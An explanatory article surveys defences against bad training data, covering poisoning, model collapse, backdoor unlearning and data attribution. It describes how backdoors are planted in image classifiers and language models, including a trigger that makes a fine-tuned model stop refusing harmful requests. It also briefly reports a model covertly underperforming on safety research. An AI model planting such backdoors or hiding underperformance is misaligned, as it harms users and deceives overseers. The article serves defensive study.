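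In other cases, the measured error rate stays low because the labels are wrong. For example, when the spam filter treats its own misfiled messages as correctly labelled, its mistakes count as correct answers. A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns from planted examples and shows only when a particular trigger is present, so it can also leave performance on ordinary inputs almost unchanged. Some unwanted behaviour is not an error. ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, for instance, raised the scores of its answers during training.

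A fixed schedule would at least retrain the model in these cases, but possibly on the same bad data. The operator has to test for the problem directly to notice it, for instance by checking error rates for each group or having people review a random sample of the spam folder. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* advises repeating bias audits after a system enters service, because new data and model updates can both introduce bias.

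## Does discarding old data limit the harm done by bad data?

A scheduled retrain uses whatever data is stored, so an operator who wants it to remove bad data must also decide which data to keep. The simplest rule is a sliding window, where each new model is trained on only the last *n* periods of data. With monthly retraining and a six-month window, a mislabelled batch from January affects every model up to June's and drops out of the training data in July.

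If the operator keeps all the data, the January batch stays in the training set. Its share falls to about 4 per cent after two years, but that may still be too much. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, note that defences against planted examples may work only when those examples make up no more than about 0.1 per cent of the dataset.

Discarding old data removes its influence only if each new model is trained from fresh weights. If July's model continues from June's weights, it starts with whatever June's model learned from bad January data, even if that data has since been discarded. Keeping only a short window of data also makes a new attack more powerful. If each model is trained only on the latest month's data, the effect of an attack ends within a month, but there are no older, cleaner records to dilute a flood of bad data in that month.

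### A vote among models from different months

Wang and Feizi's method, temporal aggregation, addresses that weakness by having several classifiers vote. At the end of each period, the operator trains one classifier on the last *n* periods of data. The latest *k* classifiers then vote on each new input, and the system outputs the label with the most votes. This requires little extra training because the operator trains only one new classifier per period and reuses the older ones.

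A record can influence the vote for at most *n* + *k* − 1 periods. The operator uses a record from period 1 to train the classifiers built at the ends of periods 1 to *n*. The last of these joins the vote in period *n* and drops out after period *n* + *k* − 1. With one-month windows and 24 voting classifiers, the limit is 24 months. That is far longer than with a one-month window and no voting, but the record affects only one of the 24 votes.

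Most research on poisoning measures an attack by the number of planted records. Wang and Feizi measure it by time, since an attacker can often post thousands of extra records easily but cannot post them in the past. An attack's duration is the number of periods from its first planted record to its last. Its earliness is the number of periods from the first planted record to the end of data collection. If an attack runs from March to May and collection ends in October, its duration is three months and its earliness is eight. The attacker may insert or remove any number of records during the attack.

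Suppose the earliness is at most *τ* periods, with *τ* smaller than *k*. The oldest *k* − *τ* classifiers finished training before the attack began, so the attacker cannot change their votes. Let *A* be the number of these that vote for the current answer, and *B* the number that vote for some rival label. In the worst case, all *τ* newer classifiers switch to the rival, which then has *B* + *τ* votes. The current answer is therefore safe if, for every rival,

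*A* > *B* + *τ*.

A tie is also safe if the tie-breaking rule favours the current answer.

If 24 classifiers are each trained on a different one-month window of data and an attack began eight months ago, 16 of them predate the attack. If 13 of those label a headline "travel" and 3 label it "politics", the attacker can bring "politics" to at most 3 + 8 = 11 votes, so "travel" still wins. If they split 11 to 5, "politics" could reach 13 votes, so "travel" is no longer guaranteed to win. Even when all the older classifiers agree, there is no guarantee against an attack that began more than 12 months ago, because the attacker may control over half the votes.

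A similar theorem covers attacks of limited duration. Such an attack may have happened at any time in the past, so the condition must hold for every possible timing. Each record enters *n* classifiers, so an attack lasting *τ* periods can reach *τ* + *n* − 1 consecutive classifiers. Long windows are therefore risky, since with *n* = 12, a single month of planted data could reach 12 of the 24 classifiers.

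The operator can check these conditions for each answer by counting votes, even if the stored data may already contain planted records. The count then shows how early an attack must have started, or how long it must have lasted, to have changed that answer.

### What the method achieved on news headlines

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 headlines that the news site HuffPost published from February 2012 to December 2017. The classifiers assigned each headline to one of 41 categories. The researchers simulated monthly updates, using only data from earlier months to classify each new month's headlines, and scored the classifiers on the last 35 months.

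With one-month windows and 24 classifiers, the method guaranteed correct answers on what the researchers call a "sizable share" of headlines against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Its accuracy was slightly below the 54.09 per cent that a single classifier reached when trained on the latest month alone. The researchers counted the classifiers' votes on clean data and did not stage any attacks. The theorems extend the result to every attack within the time limits, including kinds not yet invented.

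The baseline tests also showed how much keeping old data affects accuracy. The table gives the percentage of headlines that a single classifier labelled correctly when trained on different amounts of recent data.

| Category | Latest month | Latest 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| All headlines | 54.09 | 53.15 |
| World News | 59.00 | 25.56 |
| Politics | 62.13 | 53.96 |
| Travel | 52.30 | 62.26 |
| College | 42.30 | 57.28 |

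Older data had large effects in opposite directions, so the overall figure barely changed. It made the classifier worse on World News, which changes quickly, while the extra examples helped with Travel and College. A single cut-off date for the whole archive discards useful Travel headlines along with misleading World News ones.

The guarantee assumes that attackers cannot forge dates. A contributor might get a poisoned headline onto HuffPost but could not backdate its publication. Operators who collect web pages continuously can use the date they first collected each page. The danger is greater for an operator who builds all 24 classifiers at once from an archive whose contributors supplied the dates, because an attacker who can backdate records could plant some in every month.

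All the classifiers in the test also relied on RoBERTa, an existing language model, to turn headlines into numbers, and the monthly training adjusted only a final layer on top. Bad data in RoBERTa's training set could affect all 24 votes, and discarding old headlines would not remove its influence. The method also does not help with errors that arrive at a steady rate, such as mail that users mislabel, because they reach every classifier.

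### How attackers can exploit regular retraining

A window removes old records, but their effects can pass into new ones. Suppose a detector raises an alarm when network traffic is more than 10 per cent above the previous week's average, and an attacker increases traffic by 5 per cent every week. The alarm never sounds, yet after ten weeks traffic is 63 per cent above its original level. A detector that compared each week with the original level would raise the alarm in the second week, when traffic was up 10.25 per cent. But it would also raise alarms about ordinary growth, which is why operators retrain such detectors.

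In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) tested a more sophisticated version of this attack on a detector that looked for unusual traffic across an internet backbone, the high-capacity links between cities. The detector used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the directions in which data vary most. It treated variation in those directions as normal and flagged large departures from them. Every week the operator retrained it from scratch on only the previous week's traffic, after removing everything the old detector had flagged.

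The attacker wanted to eventually launch a denial-of-service attack, which floods a victim with traffic, without being detected. To prepare, the attacker sent extra traffic along the route the attack would use, especially when it was already busy. This increased the swings in traffic there, so the next detector learned to treat large swings as normal.

The researchers first tried this within a single week, using measurements from Abilene, a US research network with 12 sites. The detector missed 3.67 per cent of attacks without the extra traffic, and 28 per cent when that traffic raised the average load on the affected links by 10 per cent. The attacker had to raise the load by about 18 per cent in one week to get half of the attacks past the detector, and an operator might notice a jump that large.

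Rubinstein and colleagues tested a method they called "Boiling Frog", which spread the preparation over several weeks so that each step was smaller. With growth of 5 per cent a week, the detector missed half of the attacks after three weeks, and with 15 per cent it missed more than 70 per cent. They used simulated traffic because the real traffic changed so much over six months that the detector often worked poorly even without an attack. The comparison with the single-week figures is therefore approximate, but the simulated traffic was steady from week to week, which should have made attacks easier to detect.

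The clean-up did little to stop the attack. It removed only about 5 per cent of the extra traffic under the slower schedules. Under the fastest schedule, it removed much more at first, but within about a month the detector had learned to accept the extra traffic, and the share removed fell to a similar level.

Every planted record left the training data after a week, but the effect persisted because each detector was trained on traffic that the previous one had classified as normal. A spam filter's mistakes can become its next training labels in much the same way. Temporal aggregation's guarantee would not cover such a system, because its theorems assume that records dated after the attack ended are clean. If a poisoned classifier helps to select later data, it changes those records.

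Rubinstein and colleagues' defence changed the learning method but kept the weekly schedule. Their detector, ANTIDOTE, uses medians to measure variation, so a few extreme readings have little effect. The median of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 110 is 10, while the mean is 30. After ten weeks of 2 per cent growth in the attacker's extra traffic, the original detector missed more than half of the attacks and ANTIDOTE missed fewer than 20 per cent. Faster growth eventually worked against the attacker, because ANTIDOTE flagged more of the extra traffic as abnormal and excluded it from the next week's training data.

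### How old data protects against model collapse

Discarding old data can also remove good examples that nobody can replace. This may matter little for a spam filter, since new mail keeps supplying examples. The risk is greater for generative models, which produce text or images, because the web pages that developers collect for training increasingly contain the output of earlier models.

Suppose each model in a chain perfectly learns the frequencies in its training data, then generates 1,000 sentences that become the next model's only training data. If one of the 1,000 original sentences mentions the corncrake, a rare bird, there is a 37 per cent chance (0.999^1000) that none of the first model's sentences does, in which case no later model can learn about the bird. The chance that all mentions have disappeared rises to about 84 per cent after ten rounds. If the operator had kept the original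 sentences in every training set, each model would have been trained on at least one mention of the bird.

In the early form of model collapse, rare cases disappear. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a late form in which the outputs also converge on a narrow range and no longer reflect the structure of the original data. Chance is one cause of collapse, but Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) point out another in *ForTIFAI*: common methods of generating text favour likely words. Even a perfect model would therefore produce too much text about common things and too little about rare ones, and its successor would learn from that skewed text.

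Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested whether keeping the old data prevents this. They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million weights, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size, and the researchers either replaced the previous training data with it or added it to all the earlier data. Either way, the next model started from fresh weights.

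With replacement, the models predicted real test stories worse with each generation. By the eighth generation, the largest model was writing phrases such as "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". With accumulation, the error stayed level or fell. The error under replacement rose faster when the researchers set the models to favor likely words more strongly, which fits Shabgahi and colleagues' explanation.

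Accumulating data also gives each new model more to train on, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested whether size alone explained the benefit. They replaced the old data with synthetic sets that grew just as fast, and the models still got worse, though more slowly. Keeping the original stories therefore helped in ways that the amount of data didn't explain. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote those stories, which came from the TinyStories dataset, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether human authorship matters.

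Other kinds of data gave similar but less clear-cut results. For models that generate the shapes of drug molecules, the error jumped the first time the data was replaced and then changed little. When data accumulated instead, the error stayed roughly constant over eight generations. Models that generate faces eventually produced the same face over and over when data was replaced. Accumulating data slowed this decline but didn't stop it, and the faces still varied in major features such as gender but lost details such as glasses.

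### Why accumulation puts a ceiling on the error

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression. The first model fits a line to noisy data, so its line is slightly wrong. Each later model fits a line to labels generated from the previous model's line plus fresh noise.

If each new batch replaces the last, every round adds about the same amount of squared error, so after *i* rounds the total is *i* times that of the first model. If the batches accumulate, batch *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the data, so its noise shifts the line about 1/*i* as far and adds about 1/*i*² as much squared error. The total is then about 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … times the first model's squared error, and that sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

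Error grows at an intermediate rate when each round replaces the old data with a larger synthetic set. Round *i* adds about 1/*i* of the first model's error, so the total grows like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, slowly but without limit. The table shows approximate squared errors from these formulas, as multiples of the first model's error.

| Use of data | 1st model | 10th model | 100th model |
|---|---|---|---|
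| New batch replaces old data | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Growing synthetic set replaces old data | 1 | 2.93 | 5.19 |
| All batches accumulate | 1 | 1.55 | 1.63 |

Training on an archive that keeps growing may be impractical for an operator. *Collapse or Thrive* tested a compromise in which all data accumulate but each model trains on a fixed-size sample. Performance declined, but slowly. When models trained on the full archive, they remained stable even as the share of real data fell towards zero.

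A model's error can be stable across generations even though bad data has made the model worse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on the accumulated mixture does worse than one trained only on real data. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is compatible with the ceiling in the table, because the error can stop rising from one generation to the next and still remain at a level that more of the same mixture will not reduce.

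Accumulating data also helps little if another part of the system discards what the model needs. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) examines systems that first select the most useful input variables and then fit a model using only those. If the selection step drops a variable that matters, the ceiling applies only to a model that already lacks that variable.

### How much original data is enough?

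Theoretical results differ widely on how much real data is needed to prevent model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that a sufficiently high share of real data is critical for stability. In *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that errors grow exponentially without enough real data, and proposed that models filter their own outputs by confidence when real data are scarce. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) reports that a single data point from the outside world might be enough to prevent collapse.

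The analyses disagree partly because they make different assumptions about old data. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) considers a case closer to web collection, in which all data is kept and each round adds some new real data that nobody can tell apart from the synthetic data. For the simple task of estimating a bell curve, collapse is avoidable even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. The same paper notes that an earlier stability proof holds only if the first model is already close to the truth and the share of real data is large enough. These results don't give developers of large language models a safe percentage of real data, but the more optimistic results on accumulation depend on keeping the old data.

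Shabgahi and colleagues looked for a way to delay collapse when the old human text is gone. A model tends to be more confident about text it generated than about unfamiliar text, so their method ignores, during training, every word to which the model already gives a probability above a threshold, such as 90 per cent. The operator does not have to identify which documents are synthetic. Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, describes the same method and result in a news story about a paper in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence*.

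The researchers tested this on small versions of the Llama and Gemma language models over six stages. At each stage, the latest model rewrote all the earlier training text, and the researchers added one new batch of human text. The human share fell from 100 to about 15 per cent. With the new method, models tolerated more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse set in. The method only delays collapse, and its threshold must be set carefully. In a simple simulation, a threshold that was slightly too low made the outputs spread out more and more. The experiment did not compare the method with keeping the original human text.

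### Choosing what to keep

For a language model that learns from the web, a sliding window could discard the wrong data, because older pages are more likely than newer ones to have been written by people rather than generated by a model. Deleting old records makes sense when the world has changed, as with the World News headlines, but here a page's age is a reason to keep it.

Selecting records by what they contribute can work better than keeping everything or deleting by age. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a test with image generators. The first model trained on 32,768 real images and then produced 10,000 synthetic ones. The researchers pooled both sets with 10,000 new real images and chose 40,000 images from the pool to train the next model. That model did much worse when they chose the images at random than when they chose them using entropy, a measure of variety. The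 model trained on images chosen using entropy also outperformed the first model, so new data can help even when some of it is synthetic.

Accumulating data preserves the original batch, but it also preserves any planted examples or biased decisions from the same period. An operator can avoid this by deleting only the bad records, but has to find them first.

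## How much of the bad data has to be found?

An operator trying to delete only the bad records will rarely find them all. A large web dataset is too big for people to check in full, so they might inspect a random sample, find a few planted or mislabelled examples, and know only that there are many more. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) named the task of repairing a model when only some of the bad data has been found, and tested whether the usual remedies work.

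### Retraining after an incomplete search

Goel and colleagues worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. They planted a backdoor in 500 of these, or 1 per cent, by turning a few pixels white in the bottom right corner and relabelling the images as class zero. A model trained on this data handles ordinary images normally but tends to put any image with the white patch in class zero. They then assumed that the operator had found a random 10 per cent of the planted images, then 20 per cent, and so on. Each time, they deleted those images, retrained from scratch on the rest, and tested the new model on unseen images with the patch.

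Retraining did not help until the operator had found about 80 per cent of the planted images. With 70 per cent found, only 150 planted images remained among more than 49,000 clean ones, and the backdoor still worked as well as before. The researchers saw similar trends when they poisoned 0.2 or 2 per cent of the images. On PCam, a set of lymph-node scans labelled for signs of cancer, retraining also did poorly until the operator had found most of the planted scans.

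A backdoor takes so few images because it is one simple rule, in this case that a white patch means class zero. The model can learn that rule from every planted image, and no clean image contradicts it, because clean images do not have the patch. A purge that finds 80 per cent of 500 planted images leaves 100, as many as the researchers planted in the 0.2 per cent test.

Mislabelled classes behave differently. In another test, Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs, and the more of these errors were found, the more retraining helped. The correct labels contradict the wrong ones, so the ratio between them matters. If 2,500 of 5,000 cats are labelled as dogs, deleting half of the mislabelled cats lowers the share of wrong labels among the remaining cats from 50 to 33 per cent, and deleting 80 per cent of them lowers it to 17 per cent.

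In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) describe this difference in terms of regularity, meaning how much the bad examples have in common. Random labelling errors have low regularity. If the operator misses one, the new model may learn the wrong label for that picture, but the damage does not spread to other pictures. A backdoor has high regularity, so a few missed examples can restore the backdoor for every picture with the trigger.

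### Selective synaptic dampening

One of the methods Goel and colleagues tested removed the backdoor when the operator had found only 10 per cent of the planted images. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023) introduced the method, which shrinks the weights that matter much more to the bad examples than to the data as a whole.

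1. For each weight, measure its importance to the whole training set. To do this, compute how strongly a tiny change in the weight would affect the probability the model gives to each correct answer, square that number, and average it over the examples. (Statisticians call the result the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix.)
2. Measure each weight's importance to the forget set in the same way, using only the bad examples found so far.
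3. Divide the second figure by the first to get a ratio *r*.
4. If *r* is no higher than a chosen threshold *α*, leave the weight alone. If it is higher, multiply the weight by *λ*/*r*, or by 1 if *λ*/*r* is more than 1. The operator chooses *λ* to control how strongly the method shrinks weights.

Suppose *α* is 10 and *λ* is 1. A weight with an importance of 0.02 to the whole training set and 0.8 to the forget set has a ratio of 40, so it shrinks to a fortieth of its value. A weight with a ratio of 4 doesn't change. The model does no further training, so it cannot relearn the backdoor from the planted images that the operator missed.

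In Goel and colleagues' tests, the method took 1.8 minutes, while retraining from scratch took 49.9 minutes. But on CIFAR-10, accuracy on pictures without the trigger fell by 8.9 percentage points from 90.5 per cent, nearly doubling the error rate. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell by 3.3 points.

Dampening had no effect on the confusion caused by swapping cat and dog labels, even when the operator had found all the mislabeled pictures. Goel and colleagues found that with the backdoor, a few weights had extreme ratios, some around 800, so shrinking those weights broke the link between the patch and class zero. With swapped labels, no ratio reached 200, and the confusion was spread over many weights that were also necessary for classifying other pictures.

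The results also depended heavily on *α* and *λ*. Goel and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.1 to a million and reported the best result for each case, judged by a score that gave equal weight to overall accuracy and to the share of identified bad images whose classification had changed. An operator could compute that score without knowing the bad images' correct labels, but would still have to run many versions.

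### Methods that tolerate an incomplete search

*Potion* (Schoepf, 2024) develops dampening further for backdoors and tests it with as few as one identified bad image. The method dampens more and more weights until the model stops giving the planted labels to the known bad examples. It relies on the bad pattern being concentrated in a small part of the network, which is unlikely for random errors.

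REM, which Schoepf and colleagues proposed a year later, is meant to work even when the operator doesn't know what kind of bad data they have. It adds spare neurons to the trained network, then suppresses the bad pattern in the original part using only the identified bad examples. This damages the model, so REM then trains the enlarged network on all the data, including the unidentified bad examples. During this repair, every identified bad example passes through the same group of spare neurons, which makes it easier for the network to learn the bad pattern there. Finally, the operator deletes the spare neurons.

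The researchers corrupted 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, labels swapped between two classes, or a backdoor. The table shows results averaged over these three kinds of corruption and over ten shares of the bad data found, from 10 to 100 per cent.

| Method | Corrupted images classified correctly | Clean test images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| Retraining without the identified images | 53.6% | 90.5% |
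| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

Potion's low accuracy on clean images comes from the cases it was not designed for. REM did about as well as retraining on clean images and much better on corrupted ones. It also performed best on a second image dataset with a different type of network. But both networks were small image classifiers, and a language model would be a much harder test.

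In *A Cognac Shot To Forget Bad Memories*, Kolipaka, Sinha and colleagues (2024) needed to find only 5 per cent of the bad data, but they worked with graph neural networks. These models take linked items, such as scientific papers that cite each other, and classify each item partly from its neighbours, so a wrong label or a false link can affect items nearby. The researchers' method, Cognac, traces the damage through these links by inverting the features of a known bad item and measuring which neighbours' outputs change most. It then adjusts the network so that its internal descriptions of those neighbours become less like the bad item's and more like those of their other neighbours. It alternates this adjustment with training that raises the error on the known bad labels and lowers it on the remaining data.

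In one test on a network of computer scientists linked by joint papers, Cognac raised accuracy on the two affected classes from 44.3 to 79.3 per cent, compared with 90.1 per cent for a model trained on fully corrected data. Accuracy on the other classes fell from 89.8 to 82.3 per cent, although the average drop across tests with different shares of the bad data found was smaller, between 0.4 and 4.5 points on two datasets. Cognac often beat retraining from scratch and was eight times as efficient. It assumes that linked items tend to be alike, and separate pictures or web pages may have no links.

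### How many poisoned documents does a language model need?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger language models are harder to poison. Researchers used to describe attacks by the percentage of training data that an attacker controls. If that percentage determined whether an attack worked, larger models should be safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to plant more of it. The study was a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

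The researchers trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, so larger models were trained on more text. The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion weights, received either half or twice as much text per weight. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through each model's training text. Each planted document began like ordinary text, then contained a trigger phrase followed by random gibberish. The backdoor worked if the finished model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

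The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the backdoor. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the training text for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016 per cent for one with 13 billion.

Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. The researchers trained an existing model, Llama 3.1 8B, to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many planted examples the attack needed. They got similar results when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

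This makes percentages a poor target for a purge. Suppose a filter keeps the bad text to no more than 0.1 per cent of the total. The model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens, so that limit would still allow about 155,000 planted documents, over 600 times as many as the attack needed. Deleting half the archive at random would reduce 500 planted documents to about 250, which is still enough for the attack to work.

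The share an operator must find also rises with the number of documents planted. If 100 documents are too few to create the backdoor and 250 are enough, the operator would have to cut the number to about 100 to be reasonably safe. The table extrapolates from those two results.

| Documents planted | Share to find so that 100 remain |
|---|---|
| 250 | 60% |
| 500 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 99% |

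The limit of 100 applies only to this backdoor and these models. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complicated ones may require more examples. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

### Tracing bad behaviour to its source

Operators often notice bad behaviour before they know of any bad data. Data attribution works backwards from the behaviour to the training examples that contributed to it. The most direct way is to remove one example, retrain, and see what changes, but repeating this for millions of examples is impossible. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. The influence of a training example *z* on the model's loss for a test case *t* is

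−∇*L*(*t*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

Here ∇*L*(*z*) is the gradient for the training example, which lists how the loss on it would change if each weight rose slightly, and ∇*L*(*t*) is the gradient for the test case. The Hessian, *H*, describes how the gradients change as the weights change. The formula gives the effect of counting *z* slightly more, so an operator reverses the sign to estimate the effect of removing it.

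The estimate works well in the earlier temperature example, where nine readings of 10 degrees and a false one of 110 averaged 20. If the loss is half the squared distance from each reading, *H* is 1, and the estimated change in the average from deleting a reading is the average minus that reading, divided by 10. For the false reading this gives (20 − 110)/10 = −9 degrees, while the true change is −10. For any of the others it gives +1, while the true change is +1.11. The estimates are slightly off, but the false reading clearly stands out.

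For a network with billions of weights, the full Hessian would have billions of rows and columns, so researchers leave it out or approximate it, with EK-FAC a widely used approximation. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) describes several methods that leave it out. TracIn measures how closely the gradients of the training example and the test case align at each checkpoint, then adds up the results. If the gradients point the same way, a training step on the example also made the test output more likely. TRAK compresses the gradients and combines several models, and LESS adapts gradient comparison to fine-tuning language models.

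These shortcuts can be unreliable. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) notes that several studies have found influence functions fragile and inaccurate on larger networks. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), the scores can correspond only weakly to the effect of actually removing or reweighting a language model's training data.

*Delta-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) got better results by tracking changes in influence scores. The method starts from one picture that the attacked model misclassifies. It computes the influence of every training image on that output, then blurs, rotates or recolours the picture, pairs it with a random label, and computes the scores again. The influence of planted images drops consistently, while that of clean images shows no clear trend, so the method flags images whose influence drops sharply under nearly all of the changes. The operator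 then retrains without them.

The researchers tried three attacks on each of two datasets. Retraining after a Delta-Influence search reduced the attack's success rate to below 5 per cent in all six cases, while the best alternatives did so in three. The share of planted images that the search had to find varied greatly. Delta-Influence found 99 per cent or more of them in two of the CIFAR-10 attacks, and nearly all of them had to be removed to stop one of these, which spreads a faint pattern over the whole picture.

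In the third attack, Witches' Brew, the planted pictures keep their correct labels and carry an almost invisible pattern. On CIFAR-10 the method found only 19.4 per cent of them, or about 97 of 500, but retraining without these stopped the attack completely. When the researchers instead removed the other 403 and left the 97 in, the attack still succeeded every time. Finding a fifth of the bad data was therefore enough, but only because the method found the pictures the attack depended on. A random fifth would probably have included only about 20 of those 97.

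A search for bad data can work better when it starts from an example of the bad behaviour than from a known bad record. When Li and colleagues started from a planted training image in the same CIFAR-10 attack, the method found 8.4 per cent of the planted images and the attack still succeeded. On CIFAR-100, both starting points worked.

### Attribution in large language models

Xiao and Aranguri applied attribution to an accidental fault in OLMo 2, an open language model. Its developers had trained it on 378,341 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. Another AI model had graded the answers, and in some pairs the preferred answer complied with a harmful request while the rejected one refused. The trained model usually refused harmful requests but complied about 7 per cent of the time when the request included a harmless formatting instruction, such as a limit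 of 50 words. Standard safety tests can miss this because their harmful requests usually come without such instructions.

The researchers compared the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, for harmful and refusing answers. The difference gave them a direction associated with the fault. They computed the same kind of difference for each training pair and ranked the pairs by how closely they matched that direction. Then they deleted the top 30,000 pairs, about 8 per cent of the data, and retrained from the checkpoint saved before this stage of training. The rate of harmful answers fell by about 63 per cent, to 2.9 per cent. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs instead of deleting them lowered the rate to 1.7 per cent, perhaps because the corrected pairs taught the model to refuse.

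Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for a gradient method based on LESS and $500 for having a language model judge each pair. These figures exclude retraining. Xiao and Aranguri also found the fault without knowing what to look for, by grouping prompts on which the model had changed in similar ways and training pairs that pushed it in the same direction.

Simple filters can be much faster than influence functions, though fast methods do not work equally well everywhere. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models on mixtures in which half the examples were bad, such as dangerous medical advice or insecure code. A simple filter that compared activations with a direction for "evil" behaviour took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples. Influence functions took 1,161 seconds, not counting the time to prepare the Hessian. At these rates,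 a billion documents would take about 1.8 years with the simple filter and 37 years with influence functions on the same hardware, although an operator could split the work among many machines.

The fast filter did well when the bad data resembled the bad behaviour, as with medical advice. With mathematical mistakes, it sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, and the slower gradient methods were more reliable. Influence functions were prone to picking up superficial similarities. For an answer that recommended violent revenge and also mentioned privacy and speech laws, they picked out training data on legal terms, tax relief and cooking. The researchers' own method, which combines gradients with a direction for the behaviour, instead found data on conspiracy theories and crime. It took about as long as ordinary influence functions.

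Methods of searching for backdoor examples in language models can vary widely in accuracy. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) describes a search through 5,000 examples for 438 planted ones containing the word "howdy". On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the paper's new method, RISE, scored 0.99 on a model with 6.9 billion weights. An existing method, TrackStar, scored 0.84. Another, RapidIn, scored 0.05, below the 0.27 of an ordinary keyword search.

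How much of the bad data an operator finds also depends on which aspect of the model's behaviour they trace. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) used gradient similarity to look for the planted examples behind a backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B. Tracing the model's explanation produced a ranking in which 11 per cent of the top examples were planted, about the same as in a random ranking. Tracing how strongly the model favoured its chosen answer over the alternatives raised this to 34 per cent. An operator who knows only that something is wrong with the model may not know which to trace.

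### Patterns that nobody can see in the data

OpenAI could search its training data for "goblin", but some traits pass through data that contain no visible sign of them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their set-up. A "teacher" model receives an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and then generates unrelated data, such as continuations of number sequences like "845, 778, 982". The researchers fine-tune a "student" model on these numbers alone. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes responds enthusiastically about cats, although its training data never mentioned them.

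Neither a search for cat-related records nor a person reading the numbers would find anything to delete here. The operator would need to know which model produced the data and what was wrong with that model, so a record of where synthetic data came from could be more useful than a filter on its content.

The effect has limits. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it with the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Other researchers later found it in Gemma 3 4B. Cloud and colleagues did not see it when teacher and student came from different base models, so the risk is greatest when a company trains a model on the output of a closely related one. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. This is hard to check for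 the GPT models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes a model that did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. The company did not find the exact cause.

### What a careless filter removes

A search may find nearly all the bad data by flagging much of the good data too. Li and colleagues measured this for six methods. The table shows their results for the faint-pattern attack on CIFAR-10, which planted 500 images among 49,500 clean ones. The table's counts of clean images are approximate because they are calculated from the researchers' rounded percentages.

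| Method | Planted images found | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures (unusual activations) | 88.3% | 33,500 |
| TRAK | 70.6% | 25,000 |
| Activation clustering | 99.1% | 22,000 |
| EK-FAC | 100% | 16,700 |
| Frequency analysis | 3.2% | 4,000 |
| Delta-Influence | 100% | 3,300 |

Spectral signatures found 88 per cent of the planted images by flagging about 68 per cent of the dataset. Deleting 68 per cent of the dataset at random would have removed about 68 per cent of the planted ones. Even Delta-Influence flagged more than six clean images for every planted one.

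The researchers measured how wrongly flagging clean images affects accuracy on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, after planting a patch backdoor in 10 per cent of the training images. Starting from one misclassified picture, EK-FAC and Delta-Influence each found at least 99 per cent of the planted images, and retraining removed the backdoor both times. But EK-FAC flagged about 45 per cent of the training set, while Delta-Influence flagged about 20 per cent. After retraining, the model classified 68.7 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly with EK-FAC and 79.7 per cent with Delta-Influence. Starting from ten misclassified pictures raised accuracy with EK-FAC to 75.8 per cent, because it then flagged fewer clean images.

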